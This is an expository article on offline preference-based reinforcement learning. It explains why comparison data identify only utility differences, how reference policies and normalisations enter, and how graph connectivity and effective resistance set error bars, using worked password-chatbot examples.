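# Why comparison data must cover utility differences relative to a reference policy

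## Learning a policy from a fixed file of comparisons

Preference learning is the study of how to choose actions using judgements that one option is better than another. It is best known today for its use in training language models. People, or other models, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a training algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that was preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods behind ChatGPT, uses such judgements. One practical advantage, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

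The learner, meaning the algorithm that turns judgements into behaviour, often receives all its judgements at once in a fixed file. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) studies this offline case because human feedback is slow and expensive. The learner has to choose a policy using only the judgements in the file, so how good a policy it can guarantee depends on what the file contains.

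### Contexts, responses and one record

Suppose a customer asks a support chatbot how to reset a password, and the chatbot can send a list of steps, a link to the help page, or a joke about forgetful people. The question is the context, x (for a language model, the prompt). The letter a stands for a response.

Each response a has a utility u(x, a), a number for how good it is in the context x. Many papers call this utility the reward, and nobody observes it directly.

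A policy π is a rule that gives each context a probability distribution over responses, so π(a|x) is the probability of sending response a in context x. A language model is a policy in this sense. The value V(π) is the policy's expected utility over contexts and its random choices of response. If the steps have utility 0.60 and the link 0.55 on the password question, a policy that sends the steps 80% of the time and the link 20% of the time has a value of 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.59 on that question.

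The suboptimality of a learned policy is the value of a comparator policy minus the value of the learned policy. The comparator is often the best possible policy, but it can be any policy.

The chatbot makes one decision per context and then the interaction ends, a setting theorists call a contextual bandit. This simplification is natural for language models. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) adopt it in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* because the people who labelled data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, ranked responses based only on the current prompt.

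A comparison file is a list of records with four entries each: (x, a, b, which won). One record might read

(password question, steps, link, steps won).

The responses a and b come from a data policy μ, which in practice is one or more existing models, and the learner cannot choose which pairs the file contains.

To get from labels to utilities the learner needs a model of how people judge. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

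P(a beats b in context x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x, a) − u(x, b)))).

With a utility gap of 1, this gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. At a gap of 1, the worse response still wins about 27 comparisons in 100, so a single record is weak evidence of which response is better. The steps and the link, whose utilities differ by only 0.05, would split their wins roughly 51 to 49. Only the gap enters the formula, so utilities of 5 and 4 give the same label probabilities as utilities of 1 and 0.

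This is a fairly strong assumption about people. For instance, it rules out cycles, so if a usually beats b and b usually beats c, then a must usually beat c. Real judges aren't always this consistent. Zhan and colleagues allow any increasing function of the gap in place of this particular curve, which is more general but still rules out cycles.

### Offline learning when the data carry rewards

Theorists first worked out which guarantees are possible with an easier kind of fixed file, in which each record holds a context, one response and a numerical reward that is a noisy measurement of the utility. For example, the chatbot's log might record, for every response it sent, a reward of 1 if the customer clicked "this helped" and 0 if they didn't.

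The obvious method is to average the rewards for each response and send the one with the highest average. This greedy learner can pick a worse response that got lucky in a few samples. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case. The best response always has a reward of 1/2. Each of the others has a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, and appears only rarely in the file. If one of them appears once and gets a reward of 1, its average is 1 and the greedy learner picks it. With ten such responses, each tried once, the chance that at least one has an average of 1 is 94%.

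A bigger file is not always enough to make the greedy learner perform well. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any file size of at least 500 records and any loss below 0.3, there is a problem on which the greedy learner's expected suboptimality is at least that large, even though the best response makes up more than 90% of the data. This happens because the greedy learner takes the maximum of many estimates, and the maximum tends to be one of the noisiest.

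The standard remedy is pessimism: score each response by a lower confidence bound, a number that its true utility very probably exceeds, and send the response with the best score. For rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract from each average the penalty

√( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) ),

where K is the number of responses, n is how often this response appears in the file, and δ is the probability of error that one is willing to accept. Here is the password question with invented numbers and δ = 0.05:

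| Response | Times in the file | True utility | Average reward | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 900 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Link | 100 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Joke | 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.09 | −0.09 |

The greedy learner sends the joke and loses 0.35. Excluding the joke as an outlier wouldn't quite fix this, because the link also has a higher average than the steps. The pessimistic learner sends the steps. Its lower bound for the joke is below zero, which gives no information about a reward that can't be negative. That seems appropriate when the data on the joke is only two clicks.

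A pessimistic learner would pass over the joke even if it really were the best response. A learner that can collect new data usually does the opposite, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains: it raises its estimates where it has little data, tries the uncertain response, and learns how good it is. This makes sense only when a mistake brings in new data, because with a fixed file nothing corrects the mistake before the policy goes into use.

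### Why only the comparator needs coverage

The argument for pessimism takes two steps, and the rest of the subject leans on it heavily. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, set it out for the bandit case. Write L(a) for the lower bound on response a, p for the response the learner picks, and c for the comparator's response. If all the lower bounds hold, then

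u(c) − u(p) ≤ u(c) − L(p) ≤ u(c) − L(c).

The first inequality holds because L(p) is no larger than u(p). The second holds because the learner picked p for having the highest lower bound, so L(p) is at least L(c). The right-hand side is the amount by which the learner underestimates the comparator, so it does not depend on uncertainty about any other response.

In the table, with the steps as comparator, the right-hand side is 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06. The learner is therefore guaranteed to lose little against the steps, and the two jokes in the file do not affect this guarantee. Jiang and Xie illustrate a case with three responses in which the pessimistic learner chooses a decent response rather than the best one, yet its loss is still within the uncertainty about the best.

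The argument also doesn't require c to be the best response. If the best response rarely appears in the file, the same inequality still gives a useful guarantee relative to the best of the responses that appear often.

How large is the underestimate? It shrinks with the number of times c appears in the file, which is about N × μ(c) for a file of N records. For policies that randomise, over many contexts, the matching quantity is the density ratio

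π(a|x) / μ(a|x),

the comparator's probability of sending a response divided by the data policy's probability of producing it. The largest such ratio over all contexts and responses is a concentrability coefficient, C. (Rashidinejad and colleagues also divide the frequency of each context in use by its frequency in the file. The two cancel when the contexts come from the same source.) Their bound on the expected suboptimality is then of order √(C/N), up to a logarithmic factor, in the case of a single context. A comparator with a coefficient of 10 needs about ten times as much data as one with a coefficient of 1 for the same guarantee. If the comparator sends something that the data policy never produces, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

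For the password file, the coefficient is 1,002/900, or about 1.1, for always sending the steps, about 10 for always sending the link, and 501 for always sending the joke. A guarantee for the greedy learner depends on the largest coefficient, because the learner might choose any policy. Jiang and Xie call this requirement all-policy coverage. A guarantee for the pessimistic learner depends only on its comparator's coefficient, a requirement called single-policy coverage. In its related-work survey, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes the field as having moved step by step from all-policy to single-policy coverage.

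Pessimism is also close to the best that any method can do here, except when there is only one context and C is below 2. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no learner can achieve an error better than √(C/N) in the worst case once C is 2 or more. Below 2, the data policy already produces the best response more than half the time. Copying the most frequent response then does better. Its error falls exponentially in N, and it needs no rewards. But copying fails completely when C is above 2, and one rarely knows C in advance. With two or more contexts, a single pessimistic rule is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, over the whole range of C.

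Density ratios are a crude measure of coverage for language models. There are so many possible answers that most answers in a file occur once, and almost any new answer has a count of zero. Theorists therefore usually assume some structure. The simplest assumption is that utility is a weighted sum of known features of the context and response, collected in a vector φ(x, a). A file can then be informative about an answer it doesn't contain if it contains answers with similar features. Jiang and Xie give the corresponding coefficient, m′ Σ⁻¹ m, where m is the comparator's average feature vector and Σ is the average of φφ′ over the file (the prime marks a transpose). This coefficient can be finite even when the density ratio is infinite, because the file only has to cover the direction of m in feature space.

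Both coefficients measure absolute coverage, which is how much of the comparator's behavior the data contain, regardless of which alternatives were available.

### Three policies that go by the name "reference"

Comparison data introduce a further policy, which papers name inconsistently. They use the term "reference policy", and often the same symbol, π_ref, for three policies with quite different roles.

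The data policy, written μ throughout, produced the responses in the file. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses π_ref for the same policy. Changing the data policy changes what information the file holds.

The anchor policy belongs to the training objective. RLHF methods usually don't maximise value alone. They maximise

V(π) − β × KL(π, anchor),

where the KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the anchor's, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues write the anchor as π_ref, and many papers on language models follow them. Changing the anchor changes which policy counts as best.

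The learner scores each policy π by estimating V(π) − V(reference), its value minus the value of a reference policy, instead of V(π) alone. Zhan and colleagues write μ_ref for the reference and distinguish it from μ_0 and μ_1, the distributions that produced the two sides of each comparison. Changing the reference doesn't alter the comparison file, and it adds the same constant to every policy's score, so the true ranking of policies stays the same. The choice of reference matters because it can affect how precisely the learner estimates each score.

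In practice the three can coincide, which probably explains some of the confusion. In the standard recipe that Rafailov and colleagues describe, a model first learns from good example answers, then produces the pairs for people to judge, and then serves as the anchor, so the data policy and the anchor are the same model. But many teams download a public file and don't have the model that produced its responses. In that case Rafailov and colleagues train a model on the winning responses and use it as the anchor, so the anchor is no longer the data policy.

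*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses all three policies: the behaviour policy that generated the offline data, the anchor π_0, and π_ref, the policy they subtract. Xiong, Dong and colleagues also call π_0 a reference policy in places, and they note that setting π_ref equal to π_0 is a typical choice. Zhu and colleagues once use "reference policy" for the comparator. The symbol doesn't reliably show a policy's role, so a reader has to check what each paper does with the policy.

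The argument about the password log needed no subtraction, because the learner could average the clicks on the steps, and 900 appearances made the error bar on that average small. A comparison file has no clicks to average. Zhan and colleagues observe that their confidence set, built from comparisons, can measure uncertainty about the difference between two rewards but not about a single reward. So the steps could appear 900 times, each time against the link, and the learner would still know very little about how the steps compare with the joke. A learner with rewards could rely on the file covering the comparator, but a learner with comparisons needs a different condition.

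## What comparisons reveal about utility

Missing comparisons are a different problem from noisy ones. To look at them alone, suppose the learner has unlimited labels for every pair in the file, so that it knows exactly how often each response wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that wins a share p of its comparisons against another has a utility advantage of

u(x, a) − u(x, b) = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

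A win rate of 73%, for example, means a utility gap of 1. Statisticians call a quantity identified if the win rates determine it. If two utility functions produce the same win rates but give different values for the quantity, no amount of labelling will show which value is correct.

Some of these disagreements don't matter. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider ambiguity harmless for a task if every utility function that fits the data leads to the same result on that task. So the same dataset can be good enough for one use and useless for another.

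### Shifts that no comparison can detect

Take any function c(x) of the context alone and add it to the utility of every response. The gap between two responses to the same context becomes

(u(x, a) + c(x)) − (u(x, b) + c(x)) = u(x, a) − u(x, b),

so every win rate stays as it was, even if the shift differs from one question to the next.

This shift doesn't affect the choice of policy. It changes the value of a policy from V(π) to V(π) + E[c(x)], and the extra term is the same for every policy because customers ask the same questions whatever the chatbot sends. The ranking of policies and the suboptimality of each one therefore stay the same. The policy that maximises value minus a KL penalty doesn't change either, as Lee and colleagues note.

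Same-context comparisons alone don't reveal utility levels, so they can't show whether the best available answer is good enough to send or which questions the chatbot handles worst. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured the effect of this limitation on selecting good training examples from a pool of answers to many different prompts. They trained scoring models on answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. One version learned only how the ratings differed within each prompt, and another also learned each prompt's average rating. Both then picked the top 30% of answers to 1,123 new prompts. In the larger of two model sizes, the version trained only on differences was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%), but the answers it selected were rated a modest 0.118 points lower on average.

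The cancellation also requires that the policy not affect how many decisions it faces. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that it can fail in tasks whose length varies. A robot that receives −1 for every step until it reaches an exit should leave as fast as it can. If the reward for every step rises by 2, each step then earns +1 and the robot should never leave. Judges who compare clips of equal length would give the same labels in both cases, because the change adds the same total to both clips.

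### Paths between responses

Now fix one context and draw its comparison graph, with a node for each response and an edge between any two responses that the judges compared. Suppose the steps beat the link 51.2% of the time, a gap of 0.05, and the link beats the joke 57.4% of the time, a gap of 0.30. The steps must then be better than the joke by 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, and should beat it 58.7% of the time, although nobody ever compared the two. Gaps add along any path in the graph. (This relies on there being a utility behind the judgements at all. With cyclic preferences, two paths between the same responses can give different sums.)

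When no path connects two responses, the comparisons give no information about the gap between their utilities. Suppose the judges compared the steps with the link, and the joke with a pun, but never compared a practical answer with a funny one. The graph then has two connected components. Adding 10 to the utilities of both the joke and the pun leaves every win rate in the file unchanged, but it turns the joke from a bad response into the best one. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) note in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that no amount of data will resolve the ranking of two items in different components, so it doesn't help if each response appears thousands of times. A single new edge, say between the link and the joke, would determine all six gaps among the four responses, given enough labels on it.

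The same reasoning applies to policies that randomise. Each component in each context has its own free constant, so the file identifies the difference in value between two policies exactly when, in every context, both put the same total probability on each component. If one policy sends the steps 90% of the time and the joke 10%, and another sends the link 90% of the time and the joke 10%, the file determines that their values differ by 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, even though both send jokes. The difference between the first policy and always sending the link is unknown, because only the first policy puts probability on the joke's component. A learner can therefore score "always send the steps" relative to "always send the link", but not relative to "always send the joke".

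### Finite estimates and Ford's condition

A real file has a limited number of labels, which causes a separate problem that is easy to confuse with missing edges. Utilities are usually estimated by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed labels most probable. If the link beat the joke in all ten of their comparisons, a utility gap of 5 makes those labels more probable than a gap of 3, and a gap of 50 makes them more probable still. The likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite estimate maximises it.

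L. R. Ford found the exact condition for avoiding this in 1957. For every way of dividing the responses into two non-empty groups, some response in the second group must have beaten one in the first. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains the two ways to violate this condition. Either the judges never compared responses across the two groups, so there is no basis for rating one group against the other, or one group won every comparison between them, so raising the utilities of all its responses together always increases the likelihood. In a graph with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser, Ford's condition requires a path along the arrows from every response to every other.

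When the condition fails, some fitted probabilities may still be sensible. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, sort them by following the arrows. If arrows lead from a to b and also back, the fitted chance that a beats b lies strictly between 0 and 1. If they lead only from a to b, it is exactly 1. If they lead neither way, any value fits the data equally well. Here is what this gives for the steps against the joke in four invented files:

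| Results in the file | Would unlimited labels on these pairs identify the gap? | Fitted chance that steps beat joke |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 7–3 link, link 9–1 joke | Yes | 95% |
| Steps 7–3 link, link 10–0 joke | Yes | 100% |
| Steps 10–0 joke, link 10–0 joke | Yes | 100% |
| Steps 7–3 link, joke 6–4 pun | No | Anything |

Only the file with 9–1 meets Ford's condition. In the file where the steps and the link each beat the joke 10–0, the fitted chance that the steps beat the link could also be anything, even though comparisons with the joke connect them. More labels would solve that problem, because the joke would eventually win a few comparisons, but they would never solve the problem in the last row.

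How many labels does it take? For a connected graph of n responses with at least L labels on each compared pair, *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) shows that a finite estimate exists with probability at least

1 − n(n − 1) × q^L,

where q is the chance that the best response beats the worst. With three responses and a largest gap of 1, ten labels per pair give a probability of at least 74%. With a largest gap of 3, it takes about 100 labels per pair to guarantee 95%.

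Preference files for language models often have one label per pair, which is far too few to determine the utility gap. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that fitting such labels without constraints could push the estimated gaps to infinity, and that the smoothness of neural networks helps keep them finite. Theorists usually impose a limit directly. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, assume a known bound on the size of the utility weights. This guarantees a finite estimate, but when all the labels for a pair favor the same response, the bound largely determines the size of the estimated gap. A bound also cannot replace a missing comparison.

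### Every normalisation is a reference

Statistical software reports a score for each response even though only gaps are identified. It does this by imposing an extra equation. Two equations are common, according to Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*: set the score of one chosen item to zero, or make all the scores sum to zero. On the password question they give these numbers:

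| Response | Utility | Score if the link is set to 0 | Score if scores sum to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Link | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Joke | 0.25 | −0.30 | −0.22 |

Setting the link to zero measures every response against the policy "always send the link". Making the scores sum to zero measures every response against the policy that picks one of the three at random, whose value is 0.47. More generally, pick any policy α and require that its value be zero. The score of a response is then

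u(x, a) − Σ_b α(b|x) u(x, b),

its utility minus the value of α in that context. Lee and colleagues subtract the average under the data policy in just this way. So a learner that claims to use no reference policy, but reports Bradley–Terry scores, has usually chosen one without saying so.

There are exceptions. Hunter makes the strengths, which are the exponentials of the utilities, sum to one. This subtracts the logarithm of the summed strengths from each utility, and that logarithm isn't the value of any policy. Zhu and colleagues require the weights in their utility function to sum to zero. If there is one context and one weight per response, this again sets the uniform average utility to zero. With other features, the same constraint can rule out utility functions that the data could have told apart, and is then a real assumption about what people like.

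Normalisation doesn't change the gaps or join two components. If the judges never compared the funny answers with the practical ones, the gap between the two groups stays undetermined even when all four scores are made to sum to zero. The choice of normalisation does affect the error bars on the individual scores, since a poorly measured reference makes every score measured against it look uncertain.

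### What shared features change

If all this applied literally, language-model data would be nearly useless. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this data with Chatbot Arena, a public contest in which 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times. In a typical training dataset, N responses appear in N/2 comparisons, one each, so the comparison graph is a set of disconnected edges.

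Shared features make such data usable. Suppose again that utility is a weighted sum of known features, u(x, a) = θ′φ(x, a), with the same weights θ in every context. A comparison then reveals θ′(φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)), the weighted difference in features. The learner can add and rescale these weighted differences, so it knows θ′v if and only if v is a linear combination of the feature differences in the dataset.

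This lets the learner apply what it learns in one context to another. If a password question pairs a complete answer with an incomplete one, and a refund question pairs a warm answer with a cold one, the comparisons identify the weights on completeness and warmth. The learner can then judge whether a complete but cold answer beats an incomplete but warm one on a third question for which it has no comparisons.

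Features that always vary together remain a problem. Suppose that in every compared pair the longer answer is also more polite, by the same amount. Weights of 1.0 on length and 0.4 on politeness fit the data as well as weights of 0.2 and 1.2, because both sets of weights add up to 1.4. But under the first set, a long, curt answer is better than a short, polite one by 0.6, and under the second it is worse by 1.0. Collecting more pairs of the same kind wouldn't show which set is right.

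Comparisons don't constrain the weight of a feature that never varies within a pair. Suppose both answers in each pair are always in the same language. If every candidate policy replies in the customer's language, the language of the answer depends only on the context, so its weight just adds another harmless c(x). But if some policy might answer a Spanish speaker in English, the weight matters and the comparisons can't determine it. Lee and colleagues count the directions that do vary within contexts, and there can be fewer of these than features.

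All of this assumes that the weights are shared. *ResponseRank* gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code. A fitted model will output a score for both, but the data provide no basis for comparing the two scores. Neural networks make the assumption harder to inspect. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a smooth enough utility and enough comparisons, a network's estimated utility differences approach the true ones. But if all the comparisons are within prompts, a network flexible enough to represent c(x) can add any such shift and fit the labels equally well.

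The offsets that networks learn are not random. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took published reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt, which cancels any c(x). For the three models trained on pairwise preferences, this kept the ranking within each prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.15 to 0.33 points. The offsets must have held some information about quality, probably because weights learned within prompts also apply to differences between prompts. This information is useful, but it comes from how the network generalises, and the labels don't guarantee it. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's own training runs, a Bradley–Terry model still selected answers rated 0.18 points lower than those selected by a model that had also learned average ratings.

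### Comparing answers to different questions

Judges could also compare answers to different questions, such as a good answer to the password question and a mediocre answer to the refund question. Zhu and colleagues remark that their results extend easily to comparisons of this kind. Each such label depends on u(x, a) − u(x′, b), so it adds an edge between two contexts. If enough of these edges connect all the contexts, the separate shifts c(x) reduce to a single constant for the whole dataset.

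The relative level of two contexts does not itself help to choose a policy, but cross-context comparisons can help indirectly. If judges compare both the steps and the joke with the same refund answer, those comparisons link the steps to the joke through another context. With shared features, cross-context comparisons can also vary something that never varies within a same-context pair, such as the language of the answer.

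Sun and colleagues argue instead that judges make fewer mistakes when the utility gap between two answers is large, and that gaps tend to be larger across prompts. In their model with normally distributed utilities, judges of a certain skill label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average utility varies as much between prompts as utility does among answers to the same prompt, those judges label about 72.5% of cross-prompt pairs correctly. The cross-prompt labels are more accurate, but they partly reflect which prompt had the better answers overall, which a policy learner doesn't need to know. Cross-prompt comparisons also require people to have a consistent scale for answers to unrelated questions, and it isn't obvious that they do.

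### How much depends on the Bradley–Terry curve

Almost all of the above holds without the logistic curve, as long as some known, strictly increasing function links the utility gap to the win rate, so that the learner can work backwards from a win rate to a gap. The invisible shifts, the paths and components, the hidden references and the free feature directions do not change. The main alternative is Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses the normal distribution. A 73% win rate means a gap of 1.0 under Bradley–Terry and 0.6 under Thurstone, because the two models measure utility in different units. If a beats b 73% of the time and b beats c 88% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that a beats c 95% of the time and Thurstone predicts 96%. Ford proved his condition for Bradley–Terry, but one-sided results also push the estimate to infinity under any curve that approaches 100% without reaching it.

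The estimated size of a utility gap depends on the assumed curve and on the assumption that judges are equally noisy on every pair. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that each judge sees the utilities with a personal bias, and that the difference in bias between two answers follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. A gap of 1 then means that 27% of judges prefer the worse answer. If people disagree more about jokes than about instructions, equal utility gaps will produce unequal win rates, and the model's estimates of those gaps will wrongly differ. If every judge always picked the better answer, the labels would reveal only the order of the answers, not the distances between them.

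To compare two policies that each do better on different questions, a learner needs to know how much better each answer is, not just which one is better. Suppose one policy is better by 0.1 on nine questions in ten and worse by 2 on the tenth. It is worse by 0.11 on average, but a learner who knew only which answer was better on each question would probably prefer it. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true utility would do. That's right for a learner who knows the full ranking and can pick the top answer to each question, but not for this comparison.

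## How precisely a utility difference can be estimated

With unlimited labels, a comparison file determines some utility gaps exactly and leaves others completely undetermined. When labels are limited, even the gaps in the first group can only be estimated, and some estimates from the same file can have error bars many times wider than others.

A single pair is the easiest case. Suppose judges compare two responses n times, and the first wins a share p̂ of the time when its true chance of winning is p. The share has variance p(1−p)/n. The estimated gap, ln(p̂/(1−p̂)), moves 1/(p(1−p)) times as fast as the share, so its variance is about

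p(1−p)/n × 1/(p(1−p))² = 1 / (n p(1−p)).

For two evenly matched responses, p(1−p) is 1/4, so 100 comparisons give a variance of 0.04 and a standard error of 0.2. This is too imprecise to distinguish the steps from the link in the password question, because their utilities differ by only 0.05. Judges would have to compare them about 6,400 times for that difference to equal two standard errors.

### The difference covariance

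Most files contain many different pairs, so the learner has to combine them. Suppose again that utility is a weighted sum of features, θ′φ(x, a). For record i, write z_i for the difference in features, φ(x_i, a_i) − φ(x_i, b_i), and let s_i be +1 if a_i won and −1 if b_i won. Under the Bradley–Terry model the log-likelihood of the weights is

ℓ(θ) = Σ_i ln σ(s_i θ′z_i), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

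The precision of the estimate depends on how sharply this function bends at its maximum, because a sharp bend rules out weights that are only slightly wrong. The amount of bending is

Σ_i p_i(1−p_i) z_i z_i′,

which statisticians call the information matrix. If most pairs are fairly evenly matched, it is close to N/4 times the difference covariance

Σ_D = (1/N) Σ_i z_i z_i′.

The variance of an estimated difference z′θ is then about (4/N) × z′Σ_D⁻¹z. Σ_D doesn't depend on the labels, so a learner can compute it before any judge has seen the pairs.

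The variance depends heavily on the direction z. In the earlier example of length and politeness, suppose 190 pairs have one answer that is both longer and more polite by one unit, and 10 pairs differ by one unit of length and nothing else. The 10 pairs make both weights identifiable, but only barely. With these 200 labels, the estimated utility gap between a long, polite answer and a short, curt one has a variance of 0.021. The estimated gap between a long, curt answer and a short, polite one has a variance of 1.62, about 77 times as much.

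### The confidence ellipsoid

These variances are approximations for large files. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for files of any size. Let d be the number of features, L a bound on the length of any feature vector, and B a bound on the length of θ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies

√( (θ̂−θ)′(Σ_D + λI)(θ̂−θ) ) ≤ C √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²N) + λB² ).

Here C is an unspecified constant, γ is the smallest value of p(1−p) that the two bounds allow, and λ, the ridge term, is a small positive number that makes the matrix invertible. The weights that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂ that is long in the directions the file covers poorly.

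The left-hand side is an unusual way to measure error. With λ at zero, its square is

(1/N) Σ_i ( z_i′(θ̂−θ) )²,

the average squared error in the utility gaps of the pairs in the file. So the bound directly controls the error only for pairs like the ones that judges compared. A reward model can therefore predict held-out comparisons from the same source very well and still be badly wrong about other pairs. In the length and politeness file, held-out pairs would mostly test the sum of the weights, and the model could do well on them while getting the trade-off backwards.

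To get an error bar for any other direction z, apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

|z′(θ̂−θ)| ≤ √( z′(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹z ) × (the right-hand side of the bound).

Only the first factor depends on the direction z, and coverage conditions for comparison data are meant to control it.

The ellipsoid's error bars are wider than the usual ones for a single difference because the ellipsoid covers all directions at once. Five responses linked by comparisons have four independent differences. Under a normal approximation, a 95% error bar for one difference chosen in advance extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, while bars that hold for all combinations of the four differences at once must extend 3.08. A pessimistic learner needs the wider bars because it searches over many policies before picking one.

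A different estimator can't get much more out of the same comparison data unless it uses outside knowledge. Fisher information is the standard measure of how much can be learned about a parameter from data. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) uses the fact that N comparisons contribute Fisher information of at most the order of N times the covariance of the compared differences. This sets a lower bound on the average error of every estimator, not just maximum likelihood.

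### Comparisons as electrical wires

When there is one context and each response has its own utility, the feature vector for response A has a 1 in A's place and zeros elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues point out that Σ_D is then a graph Laplacian. Each diagonal entry of NΣ_D is the number of comparisons that included a given response, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of times judges compared a given pair.

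The same matrix describes an electrical network, which makes error bars easy to calculate by hand. Each compared pair becomes a wire with conductance n p(1−p), the information its n comparisons carry. The effective resistance between two responses is the voltage needed to push one unit of current from one to the other through the network. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that in large, well-connected graphs the estimated difference between two responses is approximately normal, with a variance equal to this effective resistance.

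The variances of estimated utility differences combine like resistances in a circuit. Variances add when a learner adds independent estimates of two utility differences, just as resistances add in series. Precisions (one over the variance) add when a learner combines two independent estimates of the same difference, just as conductances add in parallel.

Suppose a file has five evenly matched responses, A to E, and judges compared A with B, B with C, and D with E 100 times each. Each compared pair is a wire with a conductance of 100 × 1/4 = 25 and a resistance of 0.04. If the judges then compare D with B ten times, they add a wire with a resistance of 0.4.

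| Difference | Variance in the original file | Variance with ten D–B comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A against C | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| D against B | Infinite | 0.40 |
| E against B | Infinite | 0.44 |

The error bar for D against B is infinite in the original file, even though every response appears at least 100 times. Adding ten comparisons of D with B makes it finite. It also makes the error bar for E against B finite, although E isn't in any of the ten. Most of the variance of E against B now comes from those ten comparisons. A million more comparisons of D with E would reduce it only from 0.44 to 0.40, but ten more of D with B would reduce it to 0.24.

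Indirect evidence also makes estimates more precise for pairs that judges have already compared. If they now compared A with C directly 100 times, the variance of A against C would fall from 0.08 to 0.027. The variance of A against B would also fall, from 0.04 to 0.027, because there would be a second route between them through C. Han and colleagues prove the general version, known as Rayleigh's monotonicity principle, which states that adding a wire never raises the resistance between any two points.

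The formula also works for policies, with z as the difference between their average feature vectors. Suppose that, in the original file, one policy sends A 90% of the time, another sends B 90% of the time, and both send D otherwise. D cancels, as the joke did in the password example, so the variance of the difference in value is 0.9² × 0.04, or about 0.032.

The resistance formula is a large-sample result and can understate the variance when there are few comparisons. For a single evenly matched pair compared ten times, the formula gives a variance of 0.40 for the estimated gap, but the exact value is 0.50, excluding the 0.2% of cases in which one response wins all ten and the estimate is infinite. At 100 comparisons the formula is only about 2% too low. In a large graph, the formula may be inaccurate even when the two responses have plenty of data. Han and colleagues' error bound has a second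 term that depends on how well connected the whole graph is, and their normal approximation requires this term to be small compared with the pair's own error.

### Why counting appearances can mislead

The same number of comparisons can give very different error bars when judges spread them over different graphs. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove matching upper and lower bounds on the worst-case error for K responses and N comparisons. The squared error in the Σ_D norm is of order K/N for every connected graph, but this norm gives weight only to the pairs that judges compared. The total squared error in the scores themselves depends on the graph.

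The table below applies the resistance formula to 20 evenly matched responses and 1,900 comparisons spread equally over the pairs in each graph. The last column gives Shah and colleagues' result for the worst-case order of the total squared error.

| Graph | Comparisons per pair | Smallest variance of a difference | Largest variance of a difference | Order of total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
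| Complete: every pair | 10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | K²/N |
| Star: one response against each of the others | 100 | 0.04 | 0.08 | K²/N |
| Barbell: all pairs within two groups of ten, and one pair across | 21 | 0.04 | 0.27 | Between K³/N and K⁴/N |
| Path: each response against the next | 100 | 0.04 | 0.76 | Between K³/N and K⁴/N |

The best-measured pair is about equally precise in all four graphs. The path does badly because errors add up along its 19 links, and the barbell does badly because its two groups are compared through only a single pair. Shah and colleagues' simulations gave the same pattern, with the smallest errors for the complete and star graphs and the largest for the barbell and the path. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) shows that once judges have compared every neighbouring pair often enough, the best achievable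 error scales with the square root of the graph's resistance, up to logarithmic factors.

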